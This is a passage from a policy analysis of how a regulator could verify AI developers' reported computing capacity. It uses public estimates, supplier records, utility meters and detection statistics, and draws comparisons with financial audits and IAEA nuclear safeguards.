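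Cape Fear Advisors points out that some of the biggest arrangements between Anthropic and its suppliers never appear as a separate line in the suppliers' filings. A regulator would do better to require signed answers from suppliers about chip-hours, with penalties for false statements, than to rely on those filings. The checker could then compare a supplier's answer with its invoices and the developer's payments. A false figure would have to match records at both companies, which is harder to arrange but still possible if they share an interest. Electricity data would help most in that case, because a utility usually has much less to gain from the developer's success.

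Confirmations from cloud providers may also cover less of a developer's total compute in future. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers. For those sites, the checker would need confirmation from chip sellers and utilities instead.

### Anthropic's power and spending figures

OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power capacity as OpenAI at the end of 2025 (1.4 gigawatts against 1.9), but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on compute that year (\$6.8 billion against \$16.3 billion). Scaling Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI by spending gives Anthropic about 730,000 H100e. This is below the 90% range of Epoch AI's power-based estimate for Anthropic, which is 1.19 million (842,000 to 1.72 million). An honest report of Anthropic's compute could therefore easily fail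 a check against one estimate and pass a check against the other.

Epoch AI suggests four possible explanations. Anthropic's capacity may have grown late in the year, its chips may have been cheaper, its chips may have done less computing per watt, or the two companies may have used different accounting. Anthropic's later filings make it possible to estimate how much some of these could explain.

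The power figures are for December 31, but the spending figures cover all of 2025, so growth late in the year affects the comparison. Anthropic spent \$4.38 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra. If the press figure of \$6.8 billion covers the same costs, Anthropic spent about \$2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, or \$9.7 billion a year. Its filings imply about \$3.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026, or \$13.6 billion a year. The annual rate on December 31 was probably between the two, at perhaps \$11.6 billion.

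OpenAI's spending was also growing. If it grew smoothly from \$6.8 billion in 2024 to \$16.3 billion in 2025, OpenAI was spending about \$24.4 billion a year by the end of 2025. Anthropic's share at that date would have been about 48%, or 56% using its first-quarter average. Late growth explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

Differences in chip efficiency explain even less. About half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's central estimates put Anthropic at 68% of OpenAI's compute, compared with 74% of its power.

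That leaves 68% of the compute for about 48% of the spending:

$$\frac{0.48}{0.68} \approx 0.70$$

To account for the rest, Anthropic would have had to pay about 30% less than OpenAI per H100e-hour. This is plausible. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that one of Google's newer chips costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a comparable Nvidia chip. Anthropic may not have received the whole saving, since Google and Amazon also want a profit and some of the chips Anthropic used were Nvidia's.

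Correcting for the best-documented accounting difference would widen the gap between the spending and capacity comparisons, because Anthropic's bill includes partner-hosted compute and OpenAI's did not. If that compute was 10% of Anthropic's bill, removing it would lower Anthropic's annual spending from 42% to about 38% of OpenAI's. A difference in how power was defined could narrow the gap substantially. If OpenAI's estimate for Anthropic was facility power but its own figure was IT power, a PUE of 1.2 would reduce Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts to 1.17, or 61% of OpenAI's capacity.

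Evidence about the sites suggests that the spending ratio is the less reliable guide to Anthropic's size. At 42% of OpenAI's power, Anthropic would have had about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus alone had more than 600 megawatts of IT power in late 2025. An Amazon site in Mississippi, which an industry analyst has linked to Anthropic, had about 200,000 H100e, or roughly 265 megawatts if it all used Trainium2. If Anthropic used both sites fully, it would have had more than 800 megawatts before counting the Nvidia and Google chips it rented elsewhere. But these estimates can't show whether the total was 1.1 or 1.4 gigawatts.

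Each explanation would leave different records:

| Explanation | Record that would test it |
|---|---|
| Late growth | Cloud providers' monthly chip counts and bills for 2025 |
| Cheaper chips | Contract prices and billed hours for each type of chip |
| Less efficient chips | Chip counts by type, with power readings from the same sites |
| Different accounting | The calculation behind OpenAI's memo, and a reconciliation of Anthropic's bill with its accounts |

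Amazon and Google could probably supply most of the first three from their billing and maintenance systems. Before asking for records, the checker should estimate how much of the gap each explanation could cover. Otherwise the checker could easily keep adjusting four uncertain quantities until the figures matched.

### An order for following up differences

The same approach can work whenever a report differs from an expectation by more than the investigation threshold. It makes sense to begin with the cheapest checks, which are also the least intrusive. Suppose a developer reports 1.2 million H100e in operation on December 31, while a checker expected 1.5 million and had set a threshold of 75,000:

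| Step | Finding | Revised expectation | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None yet | 1,500,000 | 300,000 |
| Check definitions and dates | The expectation includes 120,000 H100e awaiting installation | 1,380,000 | 180,000 |
| Ask the developer | It says it rented 130,000 H100e to another company | 1,380,000 | 180,000 |
| Corroborate the answer outside | The other company confirms 90,000 | 1,290,000 | 90,000 |
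| Inspect sites or internal records | Still to do | 1,290,000 | 90,000 |

The checker should first confirm that both figures cover the same companies, use the same unit and describe the same date, then look for errors in the expectation. This step may settle many differences without implying that the developer has done something wrong. For example, Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its annual revenue from OpenAI can't be compared directly with OpenAI's costs for a calendar year.

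The checker should ask the developer for a specific explanation with amounts, dates and documents. "Some chips were unavailable" is almost impossible to test, whereas "We rented 130,000 H100e to this company from October 1" gives the checker a company to ask and a contract to look for. It is also better not to reveal the full expected figure, because a developer that knew the gap was 180,000 H100e could invent an explanation of exactly that size.

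In the example, the other company confirms only 90,000 of the 130,000 H100e, so the checker subtracts only that much from the expectation. This leaves a gap of 90,000 H100e, including 40,000 that the two companies disagree about and 50,000 that nobody has explained. The gap is above the threshold, so the checker moves on to inspection, starting with the site where the disputed chips should be. The checker could use serial numbers to find out whether the chips are there and scheduling logs to find out who used them.

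If the checker suspects that a developer might move chips or delete logs, it should secure the providers' records and visit the sites before mentioning the gap, since asking about it first would warn the developer. This order is more disruptive for an honest developer, so a regulator should probably require a specific reason for suspicion.

### When a gap remains

If the inspectors find 70,000 H100e running in a building that the developer left out of its report, the checker can conclude that the report understates the fleet by at least 70,000. The other 20,000 in the gap may well be an error in the expected figure. Determining whether the developer left the building out deliberately would take other evidence, such as emails or interviews.

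If the inspectors have full access and find nothing, the checker should recheck the expectation. A supplier might have counted a delivery twice, or some chips might have gone to an unknown site. If the checker can't settle either possibility, it should conclude that 90,000 H100e remain unexplained. It should report the size and direction of the difference and the tests it tried, instead of choosing a figure halfway between the two.

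A developer could also refuse access. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence may qualify their opinion, or decline to give one if the errors they might have missed could be serious and widespread. They give an adverse opinion only if they conclude that the accounts are wrong. Someone checking a developer's compute report could likewise say that they couldn't verify it, without concluding that it is false.

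The regulator can decide the consequences of a refusal. Baker and colleagues note that a rule could make non-cooperation a violation in itself, or treat it as a sign of a more serious one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. A milder option is to apply any compute limit to the checker's figure of 1.29 million H100e, instead of the reported 1.2 million, until the developer provides the missing records. This would give an honest developer a good reason to cooperate, but that figure would have to be accurate enough to justify the risk of getting it wrong.

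## How large a misstatement the checks could detect

The checker in the last example would investigate any gap above 75,000 H100e, or 5% of the expected 1.5 million. With only public evidence, that threshold would cause frequent false alarms. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute has a standard error of about 17%. With an error that large, an honest report would fall more than 5% below the checker's estimate 38% of the time.

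When an expectation is less accurate, the threshold has to be larger, so larger misstatements can go undetected. The figures below show how much larger. They are calculations rather than test results, because no developer is yet required to file a report of its total compute that could be tested.

### The detection formula

A compute estimate is the product of several uncertain numbers, so it makes sense to treat its error as a ratio of the estimate to the true figure. On a log scale, an estimate of 1.2 times the true figure is as far off as an estimate of the true figure divided by 1.2. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of this ratio. When $s$ is small, it is close to the percentage error, so $s = 0.05$ means a typical error of about 5%.

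Suppose the checker is looking for understatement and will accept false alarms on 5% of honest reports. If the errors are normally distributed on the log scale, the checker should investigate when:

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{estimate}}{\text{reported}}\right) > 1.645\,s$$

A false report moves the average gap up from zero to $\ln(\text{true}/\text{reported})$. For the gap to exceed the threshold 80% of the time, its average has to be another $0.842\,s$ above the threshold:

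$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{true}}{\text{reported}}\right) = (1.645 + 0.842)\,s \approx 2.49\,s$$

As a share of the true figure, the detectable understatement is therefore $1 - e^{-2.49s}$.

Epoch AI publishes 90% ranges instead of standard errors. The ends of such a range are 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the middle, so:

$$s = \frac{\ln(\text{high}/\text{low})}{3.29}$$

For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the range is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. This gives an $s$ of 0.17 and a detectable understatement of about 35%.

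### Results by developer

| Developer, end of 2025 | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | $s$ | Detectable understatement | Hidden H100e, if the central estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 0.17 | 35% | 600,000 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 0.22 | 42% | 500,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 0.28 | 50% | 800,000 |
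| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 0.30 | 53% | 530,000 |

DeepMind and Meta's lab have the widest ranges because Epoch AI has to guess how their parent companies divide compute. Its estimates for the end of 2024 are even less precise, so the check could detect an understatement only if it reached 62% for DeepMind or 64% for Meta's lab.

This check would catch smaller misstatements only some of the time. If OpenAI understated its compute by 20%, the check would flag the report 37% of the time. For a 10% understatement, as in the earlier example of a developer that reported 900,000 of its million chips, the chance is 15%. An overstatement has to be larger in percentage terms to be caught as often, because it has no upper limit, while an understatement can't exceed 100%. OpenAI would have to report 53% more compute than it had for the check to flag the report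 80% of the time.

Epoch AI also covers SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000 H100e. The formula gives a misleadingly low detectable understatement of only 20%. Most of the estimate comes from SpaceX's own statements about its chips, so using it to test SpaceX's report would be circular. The range also stretches much further upward than downward, because Epoch AI gives a one-third chance that part of a second cluster was already running at the end of 2025.

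### What the formula assumes

The other ranges are closer to symmetrical, as the formula requires, though OpenAI's is somewhat longer on the low side. A checker who used the bottom of that published range as the threshold would investigate reports below 1.25 million H100e, while the formula gives a threshold of 1.31 million.

A more serious assumption is that Epoch AI's ranges describe how far its estimates would typically miss. The ranges are partly judgements about what is plausible, and there have been few chances to test them. Epoch AI's first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was 1.8 times Amazon's own figure, which is a reason to allow for larger errors. If the true $s$ for OpenAI were 50% larger, the detectable understatement would be 47%.

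The formula also assumes that the developer's false report does not affect the estimate. If half of the understatement, on the log scale, carried over into the estimate because some of its inputs came from the developer, the gap between the report and the estimate would be half as wide. The smallest detectable understatement for OpenAI would then rise from 35% to 57%. If the whole understatement carried over, it would be undetectable, however narrow the range.

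This matters for OpenAI because Epoch AI's power estimate starts from OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts. The 35% therefore applies only if a checker has an equally precise power figure from a source other than OpenAI, such as the utilities that supply the data centers. A checker using today's public evidence probably could not do as well.

### Adding the spending estimate

Epoch AI's other estimate for OpenAI, 1.64 million H100e, comes from the company's cloud spending. At the spending rate calculated earlier for the end of 2025, about \$24.4 billion a year, this estimate implies a price of about \$1.70 per H100e-hour.

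The 90% range is 1.14 to 2.41 million H100e, which gives an $s$ of 0.23 and a detectable understatement of 43%. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because converting annual spending to a year-end rate requires more assumptions.

A checker could still improve the test by averaging the two. If their errors are independent, the best weights are 64% for power and 36% for spending, and the standard error of the average is:

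$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/0.17^2 + 1/0.23^2}} \approx 0.14$$

The combined estimate is 1.70 million H100e, and the detectable understatement falls from 35% to about 29%.

But the errors are probably not independent, since both estimates may trace back to OpenAI and both depend on what it counts as its own compute. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors, the best possible average has this variance:

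$$s^2 = \frac{s_1^2\, s_2^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho\, s_1 s_2}$$

A correlation of 0.5 leaves the detectable understatement near 33%, so the spending estimate hardly helps. At 0.75 it adds nothing at all.

The two central estimates are within about 6% of each other, but this does not show that both are accurate. With independent errors of this size, they would be that close about one time in six, so the agreement could easily be luck. Shared errors could also bring the estimates together without making either more accurate.

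### Invoices, meters and confirmations

Private records could make the test much more precise. How precise is a matter of assumption, since nobody has published error rates for these records at AI developers. The table uses values that seem plausible for a fleet whose suppliers cooperate:

| Evidence | Assumed error | Detectable understatement |
|---|---|---|
| Public power estimate for OpenAI | 17% | 35% |
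| Utility meters, with chip types known | 7% | 16% |
| Chip sellers' invoices and delivery records | 4% | 9% |
| Cloud providers' confirmations | 3% | 7% |
| All three private sources, independent errors | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| All three, with an extra 2% error in common | 3.0% | 7% |

The 7% for meters combines errors of about 5% in how hard the chips ran, 4% in the power each one draws, and 2% in cooling and other building loads. Metering closer to the chips would reduce these errors. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters may be enough for a whole data center, while measuring each chip precisely might require a device between every chip and its power supply. They suggest metering the unit that distributes power to each server as one way to count active chip-hours. Inspectors may also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

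Invoices should give the number of chips sold almost exactly, so most of the assumed 4% is for chips that the buyer has scrapped, resold or not yet installed. The 3% for confirmations allows for different dates, unclear ownership of affiliates and capacity that one provider rents from another.

A checker could have all three kinds of evidence for the same rented chips, because the cloud provider bought them from a seller and someone pays for their electricity. But adding sources can't remove an error that they all share. If all three use a definition of the fleet that is uncertain by 2%, the smallest understatement the checker could detect won't fall below about 5%, however many more sources the checker adds.

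These percentages also assume that the checker has asked every supplier. If a developer rents a tenth of its chips from a company the checker doesn't know about and leaves them out of its report, accurate answers from the other providers will still match the report. For research compute, the smallest detectable misstatement would be larger than any of these percentages, because subtracting external inference from the total increases the percentage error.

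### Comparison with the 5% used in financial audits

To detect a 5% understatement of compute 80% of the time, a checker needs an error of about 2.1%. The best combination in the table almost reaches this, but that result overstates how close compute checks come to being as good as financial audits.

The 5% that auditors commonly use is a rule of thumb for materiality, the size above which an error matters, and it usually refers to profit. For a company with \$40 billion of revenue and \$8 billion of profit, that is \$400 million, or 1% of revenue. Materiality can be smaller than the detectable misstatement, which is the smallest error a test can find. A financial auditor who sets materiality at 5% has to plan enough tests to find errors of that size, but someone checking compute against public data could set the same threshold and still have little chance of finding them.

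Accountants don't treat 5% as a firm limit either. Acito, Burks and Johnson's *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* studied companies' correspondence with the SEC about accounting errors. In most cases, managers judged the error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a lot and in more than one period. These companies may not be typical, because the SEC had questioned them. Dwyer, Brennan and Kirwan's *Auditor Materiality in Expanded Audit Reports* (2022) found that UK auditors use a wide variety of materiality benchmarks.

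The right figure for reported compute would depend on the rule, and there is a case for being stricter with a developer's first report. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, reports that three audit firms encourage their teams to lower performance materiality in the first year with a new client because the risk is higher. A developer's first compute report would carry a similar risk, since there would be no earlier checked figure to compare it with.

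### False alarms across many reports

A 5% false alarm rate applies to each test, so false alarms become more likely as the number of tests grows. If five honest developers report every quarter, a checker tests 20 totals a year and should expect one false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 64%. Testing three figures in each report would raise the expected number to three.

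The checker could keep the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5% by allowing only about 0.26% for each of the 20 tests. But the smallest detectable understatement for OpenAI would rise from 35% to 46%. It may be better to keep the 5% rate for each test and make the first response to an alarm mild, such as a question about dates and definitions. An inspection or a penalty would need stronger evidence.

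The alarms would probably cluster, because many errors recur. If a wrong assumption about one honest developer's chips makes its estimate too high, that developer may be flagged every quarter while the others never are. Errors can also affect several developers at once. Epoch AI uses the Nvidia chip specifications and chip mix from its OpenAI estimate in its Anthropic estimate, and it assumes the same range of installation delays for DeepMind and Meta. If several developers' reports fall well below expectations in the same quarter, the checker should look for a mistake in the shared assumptions before suspecting all of them.

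Some methods are cautious in ways that make false alarms likely. In one approach to compute accounting, the checker verifies how much arithmetic a developer's declared work required, then calculates how many chip-hours it should have taken. The checker assumes high utilisation to stop the developer from hiding undeclared work by claiming poor efficiency. If the checker assumes 50% and an honest developer achieved 35%, the declared work accounts for only 70% of the chip-hours, and the other 30% looks suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilisation that developers can achieve in practice, or helping the developer to reach the assumed level. Helping would mean sharing valuable engineering knowledge, which a rival government might not want to do.

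### Testing changes instead of levels

An error that affects each year's estimate by the same percentage matters less when a checker tests growth. Epoch AI's model of OpenAI adds 14% to server power for other computing equipment. If the correct allowance were 30%, the estimated number of chips would be 14% too high in both 2024 and 2025, but the estimated percentage growth between those years would be unaffected.

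If two estimates have the same standard error $s$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the change is:

$$s_{\text{change}} = s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With an $s$ of 0.17 and a correlation of 0.9, the error falls to 0.076. If a developer reported honestly last year and began hiding compute this year, the detectable understatement would be 17% instead of 35%. With a correlation of 0.95, it would be 13%. Testing the year-to-year change is no better than testing the level when the correlation is 0.5, and it is worse when the correlation is lower.

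The true correlation between the errors in different years' figures is unknown. OpenAI probably meant the same thing by "gigawatts" in each year, which would raise the correlation. Rounding lowers it, because rounding affects each year separately. An error of 50 megawatts is 8% of OpenAI's 600 megawatts in 2024 but less than 3% of its 1,900 in 2025.

Testing changes in reported compute can't detect a developer that hides the same share each year. A developer that hid 40% of its compute in both years would report the correct growth rate and pass. The method works best if the checker can verify one starting figure thoroughly, perhaps with an inspection, and then track changes from there.

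A developer could also hide its compute gradually. If it left out another 3% of its fleet every quarter, it would be hiding 22% after two years. With a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring quarters, comparing a report with the previous quarter's would flag it only about 14% of the time. Comparing it with the figure from two years earlier would flag it about 73% of the time, even if the correlation had fallen to 0.8. Checkers should therefore keep comparing new reports with an old, well-tested one.

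### Misreporting within the threshold

All these detection rates hold only if the developer doesn't know how the estimate will turn out. But Epoch AI publishes its estimates, and a developer knows how much compute it has. If a regulator used the public estimate for OpenAI and the threshold above, it would investigate any report below 1.31 million H100e. If OpenAI actually had 1.74 million, it could report 1.32 million and be certain to pass while hiding 24% of its compute.

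A developer can hide the most compute when the estimate is too low. If OpenAI had 2.19 million H100e, the top of Epoch AI's range, the same report of 1.32 million would hide 40% of it. A developer that knows the estimate can therefore hide more than the formula suggests. The regulator would still investigate OpenAI if it had 1.25 million and reported that honestly.

Better evidence is the most reliable remedy. If the estimate had an error of 3%, a developer could safely hide less than 5% of its fleet. A regulator could also publish its method but keep its estimate private, and base that estimate on suppliers' records that the developer hasn't seen. This would help only if the private estimate differed enough from the public ones to be hard to predict.

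Random checks would make it riskier for a developer to stay just inside the threshold. If the regulator inspected one in ten reports regardless of the gap, a developer that filed eight false quarterly reports would have a 57% chance of at least one inspection. Baker and colleagues mention a harsher option, in which the parties to an agreement impose a partial penalty for ambiguous findings, or a full one with some probability. This is meant to deter a developer from combining many ambiguous violations into a significant one. But if the ambiguity comes from the checker's own errors, such penalties would punish honest developers too, so random inspections seem the better place to start.

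### How nuclear inspectors set their limits

Nuclear inspectors have used the same statistics for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It starts from the amount that would matter, called a significant quantity. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. The agency also sets its false alarm rate before testing, generally at a low level such as 1%. At a 1% rate, the detectable understatement for OpenAI would be 42%.

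Inspectors calculate how much material a plant should have from its opening stock, receipts and shipments, much as a checker would reconcile a chip fleet. They call the difference between this amount and the measured stock "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal at plants that handle liquids and powders, because every measurement has an error, so inspectors have to judge whether the difference is too large for measurement error to explain.

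For large plants, the answer is often too imprecise to be useful. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes a formula that the IAEA once used for the smallest loss that accounting could be expected to detect:

$$\text{detectable loss} = 3.29 \times \text{relative error} \times \text{material processed}$$

The nuclear version of the detection formula uses the same 5% false alarm rate but a 95% chance of detection instead of 80%. At Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, with a 1% error and annual stocktaking, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. Lyman reports that the IAEA apparently stopped using the measure, and suggests that this could be seen as a way to conceal how poor the method was.

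For compute, the 95% standard is easy to apply because the 3.29 cancels. The detectable understatement is one minus the ratio of the bottom of the 90% range to the top, which is 43% for OpenAI.

No one has agreed on a significant quantity of compute, but one candidate is the amount used in a large training run. Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million H100-hours, which is 0.2% of the 15 billion H100-hours a year that OpenAI's estimated fleet could supply at the end of 2025. The significant quantity of plutonium, eight kilograms, is about 0.1% of what Rokkasho was designed to process in a year, so the two problems are similar in scale. A 35% understatement would hide enough compute for about 170 such runs, and a 5% understatement enough for about 25. No plausible estimate of total compute could rule out one hidden run. A checker would need a register of what the chips did, and Scher and Thiergart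 acknowledge that it is hard to show that the remaining unverified hours are too few for a violation.

Limits set in advance can still be disputed. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier argument that the significant quantities for weapons-usable material are not technically defensible. Discrepancies can also take years to resolve. By 1994, a Japanese fuel plant had about 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for. Much of it was probably stuck inside the equipment, but the instrument for measuring it there had an error of about 15%, or 10 kilograms, so the IAEA couldn't rule out that someone had taken a significant quantity. According to Lyman, the operator resisted cutting open the equipment until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent \$100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in late 1996 that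 the unexplained amount was below 10 kilograms.

Regulators could reduce such arguments by agreeing on acceptable measurement errors before the first report. Nuclear inspectors have a published list of target errors, most recently the Joint Research Centre's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). A similar list for compute could set targets for electricity meters, chip counts and utilisation.

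Chips are also easier to check than plutonium powder because people can count them. At nuclear sites that hold only separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects the unexplained difference to be zero and investigates any other result. A regulator could hold chip counts to the same standard and use statistical thresholds only for energy and FLOP.

Counting every item isn't always necessary, as the earlier example with delivery records showed. The IAEA starts from the chance of detection it wants and calculates how many items to sample:

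$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of items on the list, $D$ is the number missing and $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of finding none of them. Suppose chip sellers' records list 600,000 chips and the developer has omitted 30,000 of them (5%) from its own register. A checker who looked up 47 serial numbers chosen at random from the sellers' records would have a 90% chance of finding at least one omission. Looking up 14 would be enough for a 50% chance.
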